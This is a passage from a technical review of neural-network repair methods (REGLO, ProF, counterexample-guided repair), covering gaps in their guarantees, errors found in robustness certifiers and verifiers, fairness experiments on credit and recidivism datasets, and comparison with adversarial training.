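The example still works if the outer slopes are clearly below the threshold. With slopes of 0.45 instead of 0.5, pairs with an input in the middle region differ by at most 0.9625, while the outputs at −0.25 and 0.75 differ by 1.075. Raising the threshold to ε/r, which is 1 here, does not help, because the search flags the same region. Loose difference bounds might force a large enough repair, but only by chance.

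The credit network does not have this problem. Its steep region extends to s = 1, so any increase in s that enters the region also ends in it. The problem arises when a steep region is narrower than the changes in Ω, so it is more likely to affect fairness than robustness to tiny changes in pixels. Suppose a credit score rises sharply between the ages of 35 and 45 and slowly at other ages. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old are both outside the steep region, but the path between them crosses all of it.

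### Two ways to close the gap

One solution is to widen each repair region by half the diameter of Ω. If Ω is symmetric, this is r, the size of the largest allowed change. Suppose the loop has ended with a search that found nothing new, but some pair x and x + Δx still violates the property. By the gradient theorem, there is a steep point x′ between them, which must be in a repair region, or the search would have found it. The distance from x to x′ is at most r, so x is in the widened region. But the repair enforced the property for every allowed change from every input in that region, which is a contradiction. The search must also cover any points outside X that lie between the two inputs.

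In the example, the widened region runs from −1 to 1.5, which includes both −0.25 and 0.75. The hidden values for these two inputs differ by (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0). The smallest sufficient change, measured in the L2 norm, moves the weights from (0.5, 1.2, −1.2, −0.5) to about (0.438, 1.154, −1.215, −0.5), a distance of about 0.08. The two outputs then differ by exactly 1.

If Ω is not symmetric, half the diameter may be too small. For example, when Ω = [0, 1], half the diameter is 0.5, but a steep point can be almost 1 away from x. The safe width is r in every case.

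Widening the regions usually loosens the difference bounds, and loose bounds can damage the repaired network. For fairness, widening the regions only in the protected features is enough, since the other features stay fixed.

The other solution keeps the regions as they are and lowers the tolerance. It requires Ω to be symmetric and convex, which is true of the usual limits on the size of a change. Suppose the path from x to y = x + Δx starts and ends outside the repair regions, and let p be the point where it first enters one. Between x and p the slope is at most ε/(2r). Because p is in a repair region, the outputs at p and y differ by at most ε. The total difference is therefore at most

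ε + ‖p − x‖·ε/(2r).

The same argument works from the other end, with q as the point where the path last leaves a repair region. The stretches from x to p and from q to y have a combined length of at most r, so the shorter one is at most r/2. This gives

‖f̂(y) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε + (r/2)·ε/(2r) = 1.25ε.

So REGLO with an exact search proves the property, but for a tolerance of 1.25ε. Running it with 0.8ε proves it for the original tolerance, ε. In the example, both outer stretches are 0.25 long, which gives a limit of 1.125, slightly above the true difference of 1.1. With the higher threshold ε/r, the same calculation gives 1.5ε, so flagging fewer regions weakens the guarantee.

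### When the regions come from sampling

These corrections still need a search that finds every steep region. For networks that are not piecewise linear, Fu and colleagues rely on sampling and claim a weaker guarantee, a tolerance of ε + 2L·‖Δθ‖·‖X‖ "for any repair area". In the repair areas, the constraints already guarantee ε. Outside them, the formula fails if sampling missed a violation, as the network with the slope of −10 shows. It also fails in this way for a ReLU network when the user replaces the exact search with sampling.

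Suppose sampling the credit network finds one steep point, an applicant with u = 0.6 and s = 0.6. Only s may change, so the repair area contains only people with the same income. The scores of the worst pair there differ by 0.6·θ₁, so the repair lowers θ₁ from 2 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Changing s can still move the score of an applicant with an income of 1 by 0.83. The property fails for every income above 0.6.

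The repair still helped these other applicants, because the network uses the same last-layer weights for everyone. The largest difference for an income of 1 fell from 2 to 0.83, although no constraint covered that income. This may explain why a few repair areas can improve a whole network, but it does not prove that they will.

In image problems, the repair areas are a tiny part of the input region. Even with only ten pixels, each between 0 and 1, thirty boxes of width 1/255 would cover about 3·10⁻²³ of the volume. Fu and colleagues repaired 30 sampled areas in the credit and traffic-sign experiments, but the certified bounds they report were still above the tolerance, so these experiments do not prove the property on X.

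### Repair loops that may never end

Many other repair methods add one faulty input at a time to the set they correct, instead of a whole linear region. A verifier finds an input that violates the requirement, the method changes the weights to correct every violation found so far, and the verifier searches again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study when this loop ends. If it ends, the final weights are optimal, because they meet the full requirement and are the best even under the smaller set of constraints from the violations found so far.

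| What the loop repairs | Does it always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear models | Yes |
| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, for a box of inputs | Yes |
| A neural network, for a bounded set of inputs | Unknown |
| A neural network, for an unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any violation | No |

The results for linear models and single neurons assume that the verifier always returns the worst violation. For a linear model, the worst violation is at one of the input region's finitely many corners. In a larger network, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the region, and it can move after each repair.

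The last row of the table is true even for the model f(x) = θ − x, with x between 0 and 1. The output must not be negative, and the repair should keep |θ| as small as possible, so the correct answer is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, a verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, and one repair is enough. But a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, with every input below 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to correct the latest input, so θ never reaches 1/2.

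Boetius and colleagues found in experiments that repairing the digit classifier and the ACAS Xu networks usually took less time with these quicker verifiers, although it often needed more rounds. Searching first with an attack similar to PGD made repair of the digit classifier much faster still, but the loop needed a verifier for the final proof.

REGLO avoids this problem by adding whole linear regions, of which a network has finitely many. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, which describes a 2026 method for repairing control policies, also relies on finiteness to prove termination. The proof assumes that the policy has finitely many parts, that the verifier checks a finite number of steps ahead, and that each repair step succeeds whenever a repair exists.

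### Errors in the programs that compute the bounds

A program based on a correct theorem can still have faults. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three in the program that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released for their globally robust networks. That program uses Lipschitz constants it calculates to certify that no small disturbance can change a label.

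The most damaging fault was in the code that estimates how much each layer can increase the difference between two inputs. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but it makes the estimate too low when the weights are very small. In a tiny network with a first-layer weight of 10⁻⁵, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant about 6% below the true value.

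Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network is as fragile as before. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to disturbances of length up to 1.58. The researchers found disturbances within that limit that changed the label for 8,682 of the certified images.

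The program also certified any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input is exactly on the decision boundary. The third fault came from floating-point arithmetic, which computers normally use and which has limited precision. Rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights to zero, so every output appeared robust to every disturbance.

REGLO uses different software, but its bounds come from a technique similar to β-CROWN, and related verifiers have had errors too. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted violations that strong attacks could not find. Any proof that a verifier reports for one of these cases must be wrong. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported such proofs. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same pooling-layer bug in a library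 that both use. The library's developers have since fixed it. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs for fully connected ReLU networks.

General tools for checking software are not yet a good substitute. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, a 2025 benchmark study, tested seven such tools on 912 programs containing neural-network code. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and about 3% were wrong. Only ten of the wrong verdicts declared an unsafe program safe, and the rest were false alarms.

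Rounding can also undo a repair. Wurm notes that repair tools search over real numbers and then round the weights. The smallest repair usually lies exactly at the limit, so a tiny rounding error can break the property. In the credit network, θ₁ = 0.5 meets the tolerance but 0.5001 does not. Repairing to a slightly lower tolerance and verifying the rounded weights would avoid this.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The new certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It also estimates how much a layer can amplify differences between inputs with a method that approaches the true value from above. The old method approaches it from below, so its estimate can be too low even without a coding error.

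This added safety reduces precision very little. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the new certifier proved that 95.74% of the test images keep their label under disturbances of up to 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. Preparing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour photographs. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds.

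The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also treats the network's own calculations as exact, although real networks use floating-point arithmetic. It would be too imprecise to confirm many of REGLO's repairs, because it multiplies the worst cases for each layer. In the repaired credit network, the hidden layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.62 and the last layer by 1.12. Multiplying these gives a bound of 1.81 on the output difference when s changes by 1, although the true maximum is 0.5.

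## Repairing fairness around a chosen set of people

REGLO is designed to enforce its property over a whole input region, but it can miss violations between inputs outside the areas it repairs. ProF gives a narrower guarantee without that gap. For each person on a list supplied by the user, the repaired network gives the same answer for everyone similar to that person. Ma and colleagues presented ProF at the ASE software engineering conference in Seoul in November 2025. They tested it with lists of 100 people, so each proof covers only the 100 neighbourhoods around those people.

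### From pairs of people to single people

ProF turns the requirement on pairs of people into a condition on single people. In each neighbourhood, either every score must be zero or more, so that everyone gets a yes, or every score must be below zero, so that everyone gets a no. Any two people in the neighbourhood then get the same answer, so ProF needs no twin network, difference bounds or tolerance ε.

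This works because a decision has only two outcomes and the list is finite. It does not limit how much two scores can differ if they lead to the same decision.

When only protected features may change, two neighbourhoods are either identical or have nobody in common. Under the relaxed form, neighbourhoods can overlap, and two that overlap must get the same answer because they share at least one person. If a long list contains people with closely spaced incomes, they could therefore all have to get the same answer. This is probably rare for 100 people who differ in many features.

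### Bringing similar people's hidden values together

ProF first changes the hidden layers, which REGLO leaves unchanged. For each person on the list, it computes an interval for every unit in the last hidden layer, wide enough to cover the unit's values across that person's whole neighbourhood. The sum of the interval widths limits how far apart the hidden values of two similar people can be.

In Ma and colleagues' two-unit example network, both units have the interval [0, 14] over the neighbourhood of the applicant (4, 0), a total width of 28. The largest true distance between hidden values is 24, for example between (14, 2) and (2, 14), the hidden values of (8, 1) and (8, −1).

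Gradient descent then adjusts the hidden layers to shrink the intervals. If their widths reached zero, similar people would have identical hidden values and so identical scores. The objective combines each person's total width as a fraction of its original value, averaged over the list, with the usual classification loss on a small sample of training data. The classification loss stops the hidden values from becoming the same for everybody.

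Earlier methods also tried to bring the network's outputs for similar people closer together, but they used sampled pairs and could miss an unfairly treated pair that was not sampled. The intervals cover every pair in the neighbourhood. In the tests, the interval widths fell steadily over 200 rounds while the classification loss stayed roughly level. The widths did not reach zero, so this step alone does not prove that the network is fair.

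### Solving for the last layer

ProF next freezes the hidden layers and looks for the smallest change to the last-layer weights and output bias that gives everyone within each neighbourhood the same prediction. It measures the change with the L1 norm.

The simplest version uses the box formed by the intervals. The worst case for each unit is at one end of its interval, so the constraints are easy to write down. But the box includes combinations of hidden values that no applicant produces, so ProF uses linear bounds instead. Duality then removes the products of unknown weights and unknown hidden values, as it does in REGLO.

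The choice between yes and no needs one more device. For person i, let LBᵢ be a proved lower limit on the scores in the neighbourhood and UBᵢ a proved upper limit. A variable Zᵢ, which must be 0 or 1, goes into two constraints with a very large number M:

LBᵢ ≥ −M(1 − Zᵢ) and UBᵢ < M·Zᵢ.

If Zᵢ = 1, the first constraint becomes LBᵢ ≥ 0 and the second has no effect, so everyone gets a yes. If Zᵢ = 0, the second constraint becomes UBᵢ < 0 and everyone gets a no. The solver chooses Zᵢ together with the new weights, so the problem is a MILP with one 0/1 variable for each person on the list, regardless of the network's size. Ma and colleagues expect this to help with larger networks, although solving time can still grow exponentially with the length of the list.

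A solution always exists, because a constant network treats every neighbourhood consistently. Ma and colleagues also prove that linear bounds never require a larger change than the box does. The theorem does not cover accuracy, but the linear bounds gave higher accuracy in their experiments.

Solvers accept values that are slightly off a whole number, and multiplying such an error in Zᵢ by a huge M can loosen both constraints at once. The experiments therefore include a separate check of the repaired network. If a neighbourhood is finite, the check runs the network on every member. Otherwise, it computes the exact range of scores with another MILP.

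### The repair worked by hand

The example network has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂) and output

y = 1 − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂.

Two applicants are similar if their values of x₂ differ by at most 1. Their protected feature x₁ can take any value from 0 to 8. The network approves the applicant (4, 0) but rejects the similar applicant (8, 1).

Suppose the repair skips the first step and changes both weights to −w. Everyone in the neighbourhood gets a yes if w·(h₁ + h₂) never exceeds 1, so the repair depends on how large h₁ + h₂ could be.

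With box bounds, both units could be 14 at once, so the sum could be 28. The linear bounds are

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

Adding them cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. The true maximum is 16, because the sum is 2x₁ when both units are active and at most 12 when only one is.

| Description of the hidden values | Largest h₁ + h₂ | New weights | Change per weight | New score of (8, 0) |
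|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box bounds | 28 | −0.0357 | 0.0643 | 0.43 |
| Linear bounds | 19.6 | −0.0510 | 0.0490 | 0.18 |
| Exact set | 16 | −0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0 |

Linear bounds remove a little over half of the unnecessary change. Under these bounds, the smallest repair also changes both weights equally. For new weights −w₁ and −w₂, the constraint is 9.8(w₁ + w₂) + 4.2|w₁ − w₂| ≤ 1, which penalises any difference between w₁ and w₂. Under box bounds, only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters as long as neither is negative, so the solver could make about 78% of the total change to one unit, reducing its weight to zero, without making the repair larger.

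In this example, the neighbourhood of (4, 0) is the network's entire input space, so all three repairs approve everybody. In real data, most features are not protected and must match closely, so a neighbourhood is a small part of the input space and different neighbourhoods can get different answers.

### Tests on four datasets

Ma and colleagues repaired networks for four standard datasets. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a defendant will reoffend (Compas), whether a loan applicant is a good or bad risk (German Credit), and whether a client will take out a term deposit (Bank). For each network, they chose 100 people at random from the training data as the repair set. They also gave every method a sample of training data to preserve accuracy, with 100 people for German Credit and 500 for the others.

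They compared ProF with three methods that give no proof. One of these, *FLIP*, adds copies of the training examples with the protected feature changed and the label unchanged, then trains the network further.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents *CARE*. The method sets each hidden neuron's value and observes the effect to estimate how strongly that neuron causes the unwanted behaviour. It then adjusts the 10% of neurons with the largest effects, using particle swarm optimisation, a trial-and-error search in which many candidate repairs move towards the best ones found so far. Sun and colleagues designed CARE's fairness repair to equalise approval rates between groups, so a test of individual fairness may put it at a disadvantage.

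*Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents *GRFT*. This method adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the network's output for a person and its outputs for versions of that person with different protected attributes.

The next table shows averages over nine combinations of a dataset and one protected feature. A case is unfair if changing the protected feature can change the answer. The random inputs are 100,000 points from the whole input space.

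| Method | Unfair in repair set | Unfair in full dataset | Unfair among random inputs | Accuracy change (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 9.22% | 10.56% | 4.79% | – | – |
| FLIP | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% | −1.81 | about 1 s |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 3.49% | −2.37 | 244 s |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% | −3.32 | about 1 s |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% | −2.27 | 18 s |

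The nine results for the full datasets before repair actually average 10.06%, so the printed 10.56% seems to be a slip, but it hardly affects the comparison. ProF removed far more unfairness than the other methods and lost about half a point more accuracy than FLIP. The individual results vary a lot:

| Dataset and protected feature | Unfair in full dataset, before → after ProF | Accuracy, before → after ProF |
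|---|---|---|
| Compas, gender | 1.80% → 0% | 73.85% → 72.06% |
| Compas, race | 8.77% → 0% | 73.85% → 72.47% |
| Compas, age | 44.86% → 0.49% | 73.85% → 70.28% |
| Adult, gender | 2.74% → 0.79% | 85.24% → 82.50% |
| Adult, race | 4.15% → 1.48% | 85.24% → 82.05% |
| Adult, age | 21.64% → 0.83% | 85.24% → 83.67% |
| German Credit, gender | 2.60% → 0% | 72.67% → 69.67% |
| German Credit, age | 2.90% → 0% | 72.67% → 69.67% |
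| Bank, age | 1.12% → 0.29% | 89.53% → 89.35% |

ProF's most impressive result is on Compas with age as the protected feature. Before repair, changing the age could change the network's answer for almost half of the defendants. ProF reduced this to below 1% and lost 3.6 points of accuracy, while GRFT lost more than 10 points and still left 19.91% of the dataset unfair. On Adult with race as the protected feature, however, GRFT left fewer unfair cases than ProF, 0.64% against 1.48%.

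The repaired networks may have perfect fairness results on German Credit because they give everyone the same answer. In that dataset 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a network that approves everyone is right about 70% of the time. Both repaired networks have an accuracy of 69.67%, and neither produced any unfair cases in the dataset or among the random inputs. The published results are not enough to tell whether the networks give everyone the same answer, but this has happened with another method. Quan and colleagues found no violations on German Credit or Compas after one repair based on multitask learning, because the repaired networks gave the same output for every input.

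Accuracy is not very informative for Bank either, since about 88% of the clients declined the deposit. The best evidence that ProF can keep a network useful therefore comes from Adult and Compas.

### How fair is the comparison?

GRFT's large loss of accuracy may be due more to the small training sample than to the method. In their own tests, Quan and colleagues used the full training data and different networks. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 79.8%, and their search tool found about 99% fewer violations than before the repair. Someone who has the full training data may get a similar improvement from GRFT with a smaller loss of accuracy, though without a proof.

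The tests also leave out a crude baseline, which is to enter the same age, race or gender for everybody. This would bring all three measures of unfairness to zero, while ProF still leaves some unfair cases on two of them, but how much accuracy it would lose is unknown. Repair may therefore be no better than this baseline when only protected features can change.

### Several protected features and relaxed similarity

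Ma and colleagues also ran two harder sets of tests. In seven settings, two protected features could change at once, so each person had more similar people to be compared with and more chances of a different answer. In six others, one ordinary feature could also differ slightly: working hours by one hour a week in Adult, duration by one unit in Bank and credit amount by 100 in German Credit. They left out CARE because its software could not handle several protected features.

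| Unfair in full dataset | Before repair | FLIP | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two protected features | 26.26% | 8.74% | 9.46% | 1.85% |
| Relaxed similarity | 6.68% | 4.53% | 2.04% | 0.52% |

ProF again left no unfair case in any repair set. Under relaxed similarity, FLIP slightly raised the share of unfair cases, from 4.67% before the repair to 4.83% after it. Ma and colleagues suggest that this happened because FLIP's extra training examples change only the protected feature. Across the harder tests, accuracy fell by an average of 2.90 points for ProF, 2.12 for FLIP and 5.03 for GRFT.

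The relaxed tests matter most for judging ProF, because the crude baseline does not guarantee the relaxed property. But most of these tests relax the property very little. On Adult with age, letting working hours differ by one raises the share of unfair cases before repair only from 21.64% to 21.98%. The exception is Bank, where the share among random inputs rises from 6.67% to 23.75%. ProF reduced that share to 2.75%, while GRFT reduced it to 6.82% and FLIP to 18.80%.

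### Attacks by four fairness testers

Random inputs can miss violations that a deliberate search finds. Ma and colleagues therefore ran four *fairness testers* on the repaired networks. These programs search for people for whom the network's answer depends on a protected feature. As Quan and colleagues explain, most such programs first look for violations across the input space and then search for more near each one. ADF and EIDIG follow the network's gradients in both phases. NeuronFair uses gradients only from neurons it identifies as biased. GRFT's tester, which is separate from its repair method, combines and mutates inputs with a genetic algorithm and then makes small random changes to the violations it finds.

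The table gives the number of violations found after the repair, divided by the number found before it. Each figure is an average over 16 settings.

| Repair method | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT's tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| CARE | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GRFT | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ProF | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

GRFT's tester is probably the most reliable of the four here. On networks that Quan and colleagues had retrained with flipped features, it found an average of 7,217 violations per dataset, while ADF found 979. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which give a gradient-based search less guidance. A low ratio for ADF, EIDIG or NeuronFair may therefore be partly due to the remaining violations being harder to find.

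ProF's repair also worked less well than the averages suggest on Adult with race as the protected feature, where GRFT's tester still found 74% as many violations after the repair as before it. On German Credit, all four testers found no violations after the repair, but they would also find none if the repaired networks gave everyone the same answer.

### What the proof adds to the measurements

The theorem guarantees zero unfair cases in the neighbourhoods of the 100 listed people. All the other improvements are measured rather than guaranteed. On Adult, for example, the answer could still change with race for 1.48% of the dataset, or about 720 people. The testers' results show that searching among invented applicants can find many more such cases.

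Even for the listed people, the proof is sometimes unnecessary. If gender has two values and nothing else may change, 100 neighbourhoods contain 200 profiles. Running the network on all of them takes almost no time and shows whether it treats them fairly. Age in whole years gives perhaps 70 versions of each person, or about 7,000 profiles, which is still easy to check. In three of the nine single-feature settings, all three methods without a proof also reached zero on the repair set, and this check would have confirmed it.

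A proof is necessary when a feature such as income can take any value in a range, because nobody can list all the similar people. The bounds also help during repair, where they cover everyone in a neighbourhood at once. This may explain why ProF's improvements carry over so well to people outside the list, although the experiments do not separate this effect from ProF's other differences from the baselines.

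The value of the guarantee also depends on which people are chosen. Before repair, about 91% of the neighbourhoods in the randomly chosen repair sets were fair. A lender could list 100 people whose neighbourhoods were already fair, leave the network unchanged and truthfully claim a proof of fairness for all of them. A regulator who relies on this kind of proof would therefore need to choose the list or require a random one.

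### Features that stand in for the protected one

A network that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate by race through ZIP code. A first name can likewise stand in for gender, as *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) points out. ProF compares people who have the same ZIP code and name, so it cannot detect discrimination through either one.

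They reply by treating the substitute as a protected feature too. They describe a small network that refuses large loans to older people. If it takes ZIP code as input instead of age, and older people live in certain areas, declaring ZIP code sensitive still exposes the bias. ProF accepts several protected features, so its user could do the same.

This works for a feature a lender can do without, but is much less practical for income. Average incomes also differ between groups, and a lender who protected every such feature would have little left to base a decision on.

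The recorded features may be biased. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that individual fairness then applies only to people who look similar in the data, with no guarantee for people who are similar in reality. Dwork and colleagues allow for an adjusted measure of similarity, which they compare to how some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. ProF's neighbourhoods have no such adjustment, though its user could correct the data beforehand.

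The opposite problem arises when a protected feature should affect the decision. Urban and colleagues describe a lender who intends to treat applicants above a certain age differently when they ask for large loans. ProF would remove this difference around every person on the list, since it cannot distinguish intended differences from accidental ones.

### Differences between groups

Suppose a network approves everyone with an income above 0.5 and ignores all other features. If 60% of one group and 30% of another earn more than that, the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. The network meets ProF's definition of fairness, but it would fail the test that Sun and colleagues use for CARE, which limits the difference in approval rates between groups.

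Dwork and colleagues show that individual fairness guarantees similar rates across two groups exactly when the *earthmover distance* between them is small. This is the smallest average distance, under the similarity measure, that members of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. For groups that are far apart, they propose enforcing equal rates and treating similar people as similarly as possible within that limit.

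Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two goals traded off in this compromise do not conflict in principle. He describes an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns attributes such disputes to unstated assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness. The man has a good case if the recorded qualifications are a fair basis for comparison, but his claim to be equally qualified is weaker if they reflect earlier discrimination. A repair cannot settle this, so whoever orders it has to decide beforehand which features are a fair basis for the decision.

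Equal group rates are not enough either. Quan and colleagues note that a network can favour a group in some situations and disadvantage it in others. These effects can cancel out in the overall rates, even though many individuals would get a different answer if they belonged to the other group.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises individual fairness for picking out isolated cases and missing discrimination against whole subgroups. This criticism also applies to ProF's results, because the percentage on Adult would be the same whether the roughly 720 remaining cases were spread evenly or concentrated in one small group.

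### Wrong decisions applied consistently

In ProF's last step, the solver picks yes or no for each neighbourhood, choosing the combination that needs the smallest total change to the weights. It does not use the correct answers for the people on the list. A creditworthy applicant and everyone similar may therefore all be refused, and the repair still counts as a success. Only the sample of training data in the first step encourages correct answers, and the proof does not cover that effect.

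Individual fairness itself has the same weakness. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) divides comparative justice into two rules: treat similar cases similarly and treat dissimilar cases differently. Individual fairness enforces only the first rule and ignores what each person deserves.

One alternative, which Binns also discusses, is to require that a less qualified person is never favoured over a more qualified one. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objects that this needs strong assumptions about how the recorded features relate to true qualifications, which the algorithm cannot observe. Dwork and colleagues instead treat fairness as a constraint, separate from accuracy, and the user picks the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

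ProF could move closer to this by fixing Zᵢ to the correct answer wherever it is known. The proof would then guarantee that those people get correct answers as well as consistent ones. But if the list contained both answers, a constant network would no longer be an acceptable repair. The last layer would have to separate the neighbourhoods that need a yes from those that need a no, and the hidden values may make this impossible, in which case there would be no solution.

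### Deciding who counts as similar

Every version of individual fairness depends on a judgement about which people are similar. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this definition of fairness circular, because choosing a similarity measure already requires an idea of what is fair. It concludes that individual fairness is a tool for implementing a notion of fairness that someone has already chosen. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that the meaning of similarity between people is contested, and that similarity is hard to measure even after everyone has agreed on a meaning.

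Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence. Binns describes methods that learn a similarity measure from data, and another that derives it from the judgements of a panel of ethical experts who compare pairs of candidates. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, so that people can at least argue about it.

ProF meets that demand quite well. Its neighbourhoods are simple enough to publish, and anyone can dispute whether two applicants whose loan requests differ by 100 are similar. But a published measure can still be a poor one. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) proves that someone who predicts scores can manipulate individual fairness, and argues that it is a very weak requirement for some choices of features and similarity measure.

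## Robustness and accuracy after repair, compared with adversarial training

The main alternative to repairing a finished network is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Fu and colleagues compared REGLO with adversarial training on credit decisions and traffic signs. The repaired networks had much smaller output differences and were more accurate in seven of eight tests, but none was proven robust at the chosen tolerance. The comparison also has a serious weakness, because its robustness measures depend on the size of the network's scores.

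### Training on the worst input an attack can find

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low *loss*, a number that is high when the network's outputs for the training examples are far from the correct labels. Adversarial training first looks for the permitted change to each example that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example. Let W stand for all the network's weights, L for the loss and y for the correct label. In the notation used here, the problem that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, set out is

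min over W of Σ max over Δx in Ω of L(f(x + Δx), y),

where the sum runs over the training examples. This is a *min-max problem*, because each choice of weights has to do well against the worst change for those weights.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually too expensive, so most versions approximate it with PGD. If every pixel may change by up to r, one step of PGD is

Δx ← clip(Δx + α·sign(g), −r, r).

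Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and "clip" cuts each value back to the permitted range. Every step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. According to *SORA* (2026), training with ten steps takes 11 passes in each direction per batch of examples, compared with one for ordinary training.

PGD can miss the worst change, as it can in the small credit network. For an applicant with u = 0.6 and s = 0, moving s to 1 raises the score by 1.2, but the score doesn't change until s reaches 0.4. If PGD starts at s = 0, the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves and finds no difference. If it starts at s = 0.5, it climbs to s = 1 and finds the full 1.2. Five random starts would all miss the difference only about 1% of the time, but in an image with thousands of pixels, good starting points can be much rarer.

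Even if the attack always found the worst perturbation, adversarial training would not prove that the network is robust. Training lowers the total loss without forcing the loss on every example below a limit, and it covers only inputs near the training examples.

Robustness scores measured with attacks can therefore fall when someone finds a better attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One classifier classified 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but another attack reduced this to 73.10%.

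### How Fu and colleagues measured robustness

For each network, Fu and colleagues used ITNE to compute a proved upper bound on the output difference over the region X. They also ran PGD from randomly sampled inputs in X and reported the largest output difference it found. The true maximum lies between these two figures. Their third measure was the share of the sampled pairs whose output difference exceeds the tolerance.

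*Provable repair of neural networks for global robustness and individual fairness* compares REGLO with adversarial training on the original data and with fine-tuning on violations that PGD found in X. It also tests fine-tuning and REGLO after adversarial training. The comparison somewhat favours REGLO over adversarial training, because REGLO works directly on output differences in X, while adversarial training tries to keep the labels correct near the training examples.

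### Credit decisions when only age may change

The first experiment used a ReLU network that classifies loan applicants in the German Credit dataset as good or bad risks. Only age could change, and the tolerance was 0.01. REGLO repaired 30 sampled areas. These are the results for applicants of all ages:

| Method | Proved bound | Largest difference PGD found | Violations | Accuracy | Total time |
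|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 12.5 | 1.31 | 75.5% | 76.6% | 26 s |
| Standard, then fine-tuning | 9.0 | 0.7 | 57.4% | 68.3% | 44 s |
| Standard, then REGLO | 0.29 | 0.028 | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77 s |
| Adversarial training | 4.69 | 0.135 | 26.9% | 69% | 38 s |
| Adversarial, then fine-tuning | 4.52 | 0.11 | 1.5% | 69% | 56 s |
| Adversarial, then REGLO | 0.26 | 0.008 | 0.0% | 69% | 89 s |

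REGLO lowered the proved bound by a factor of 43 and accuracy by one point. But the new bound is still 29 times the tolerance, so it does not prove the property. PGD found a difference of 0.028, almost three times the tolerance, so the property is false for this network. Fu and colleagues conclude from the 0.0% share of violations that even PGD could not find a counterexample, but their own figure of 0.028 contradicts this. For people aged 65 and over, PGD also found a difference just above the tolerance, 0.0101, although the share of violations is 0.0%.

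As with ProF, the baseline for accuracy on this dataset is about 70%, which a network achieves by approving everyone. The adversarially trained network scored 69% and stayed there after fine-tuning and after every repair. The simplest explanation is that it gives everyone, or almost everyone, the same answer, and that about 69% of the test applicants are good risks. Its scores still vary with age, but perhaps never enough to change a decision. If so, its decisions are already perfectly fair, but they are useless for telling good risks from bad ones.

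Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even when some are worse than others. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* assigns a penalty of 5 units to approving a bad risk and 1 unit to refusing a good one. For the 1,000 people in the dataset, approving everyone would incur 1,500 units and refusing everyone only 700, although refusing everyone is right just 30% of the time. A repair that loses one point of accuracy could therefore do little or much harm, depending on which decisions it changes.

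The widely used German credit dataset has severe errors in the explanations of its codes, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version. Fu and colleagues probably used the uncorrected version, since they cite a 2017 edition of the repository. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and bad risks make up a far larger share of the sample than they did of the bank's real customers.

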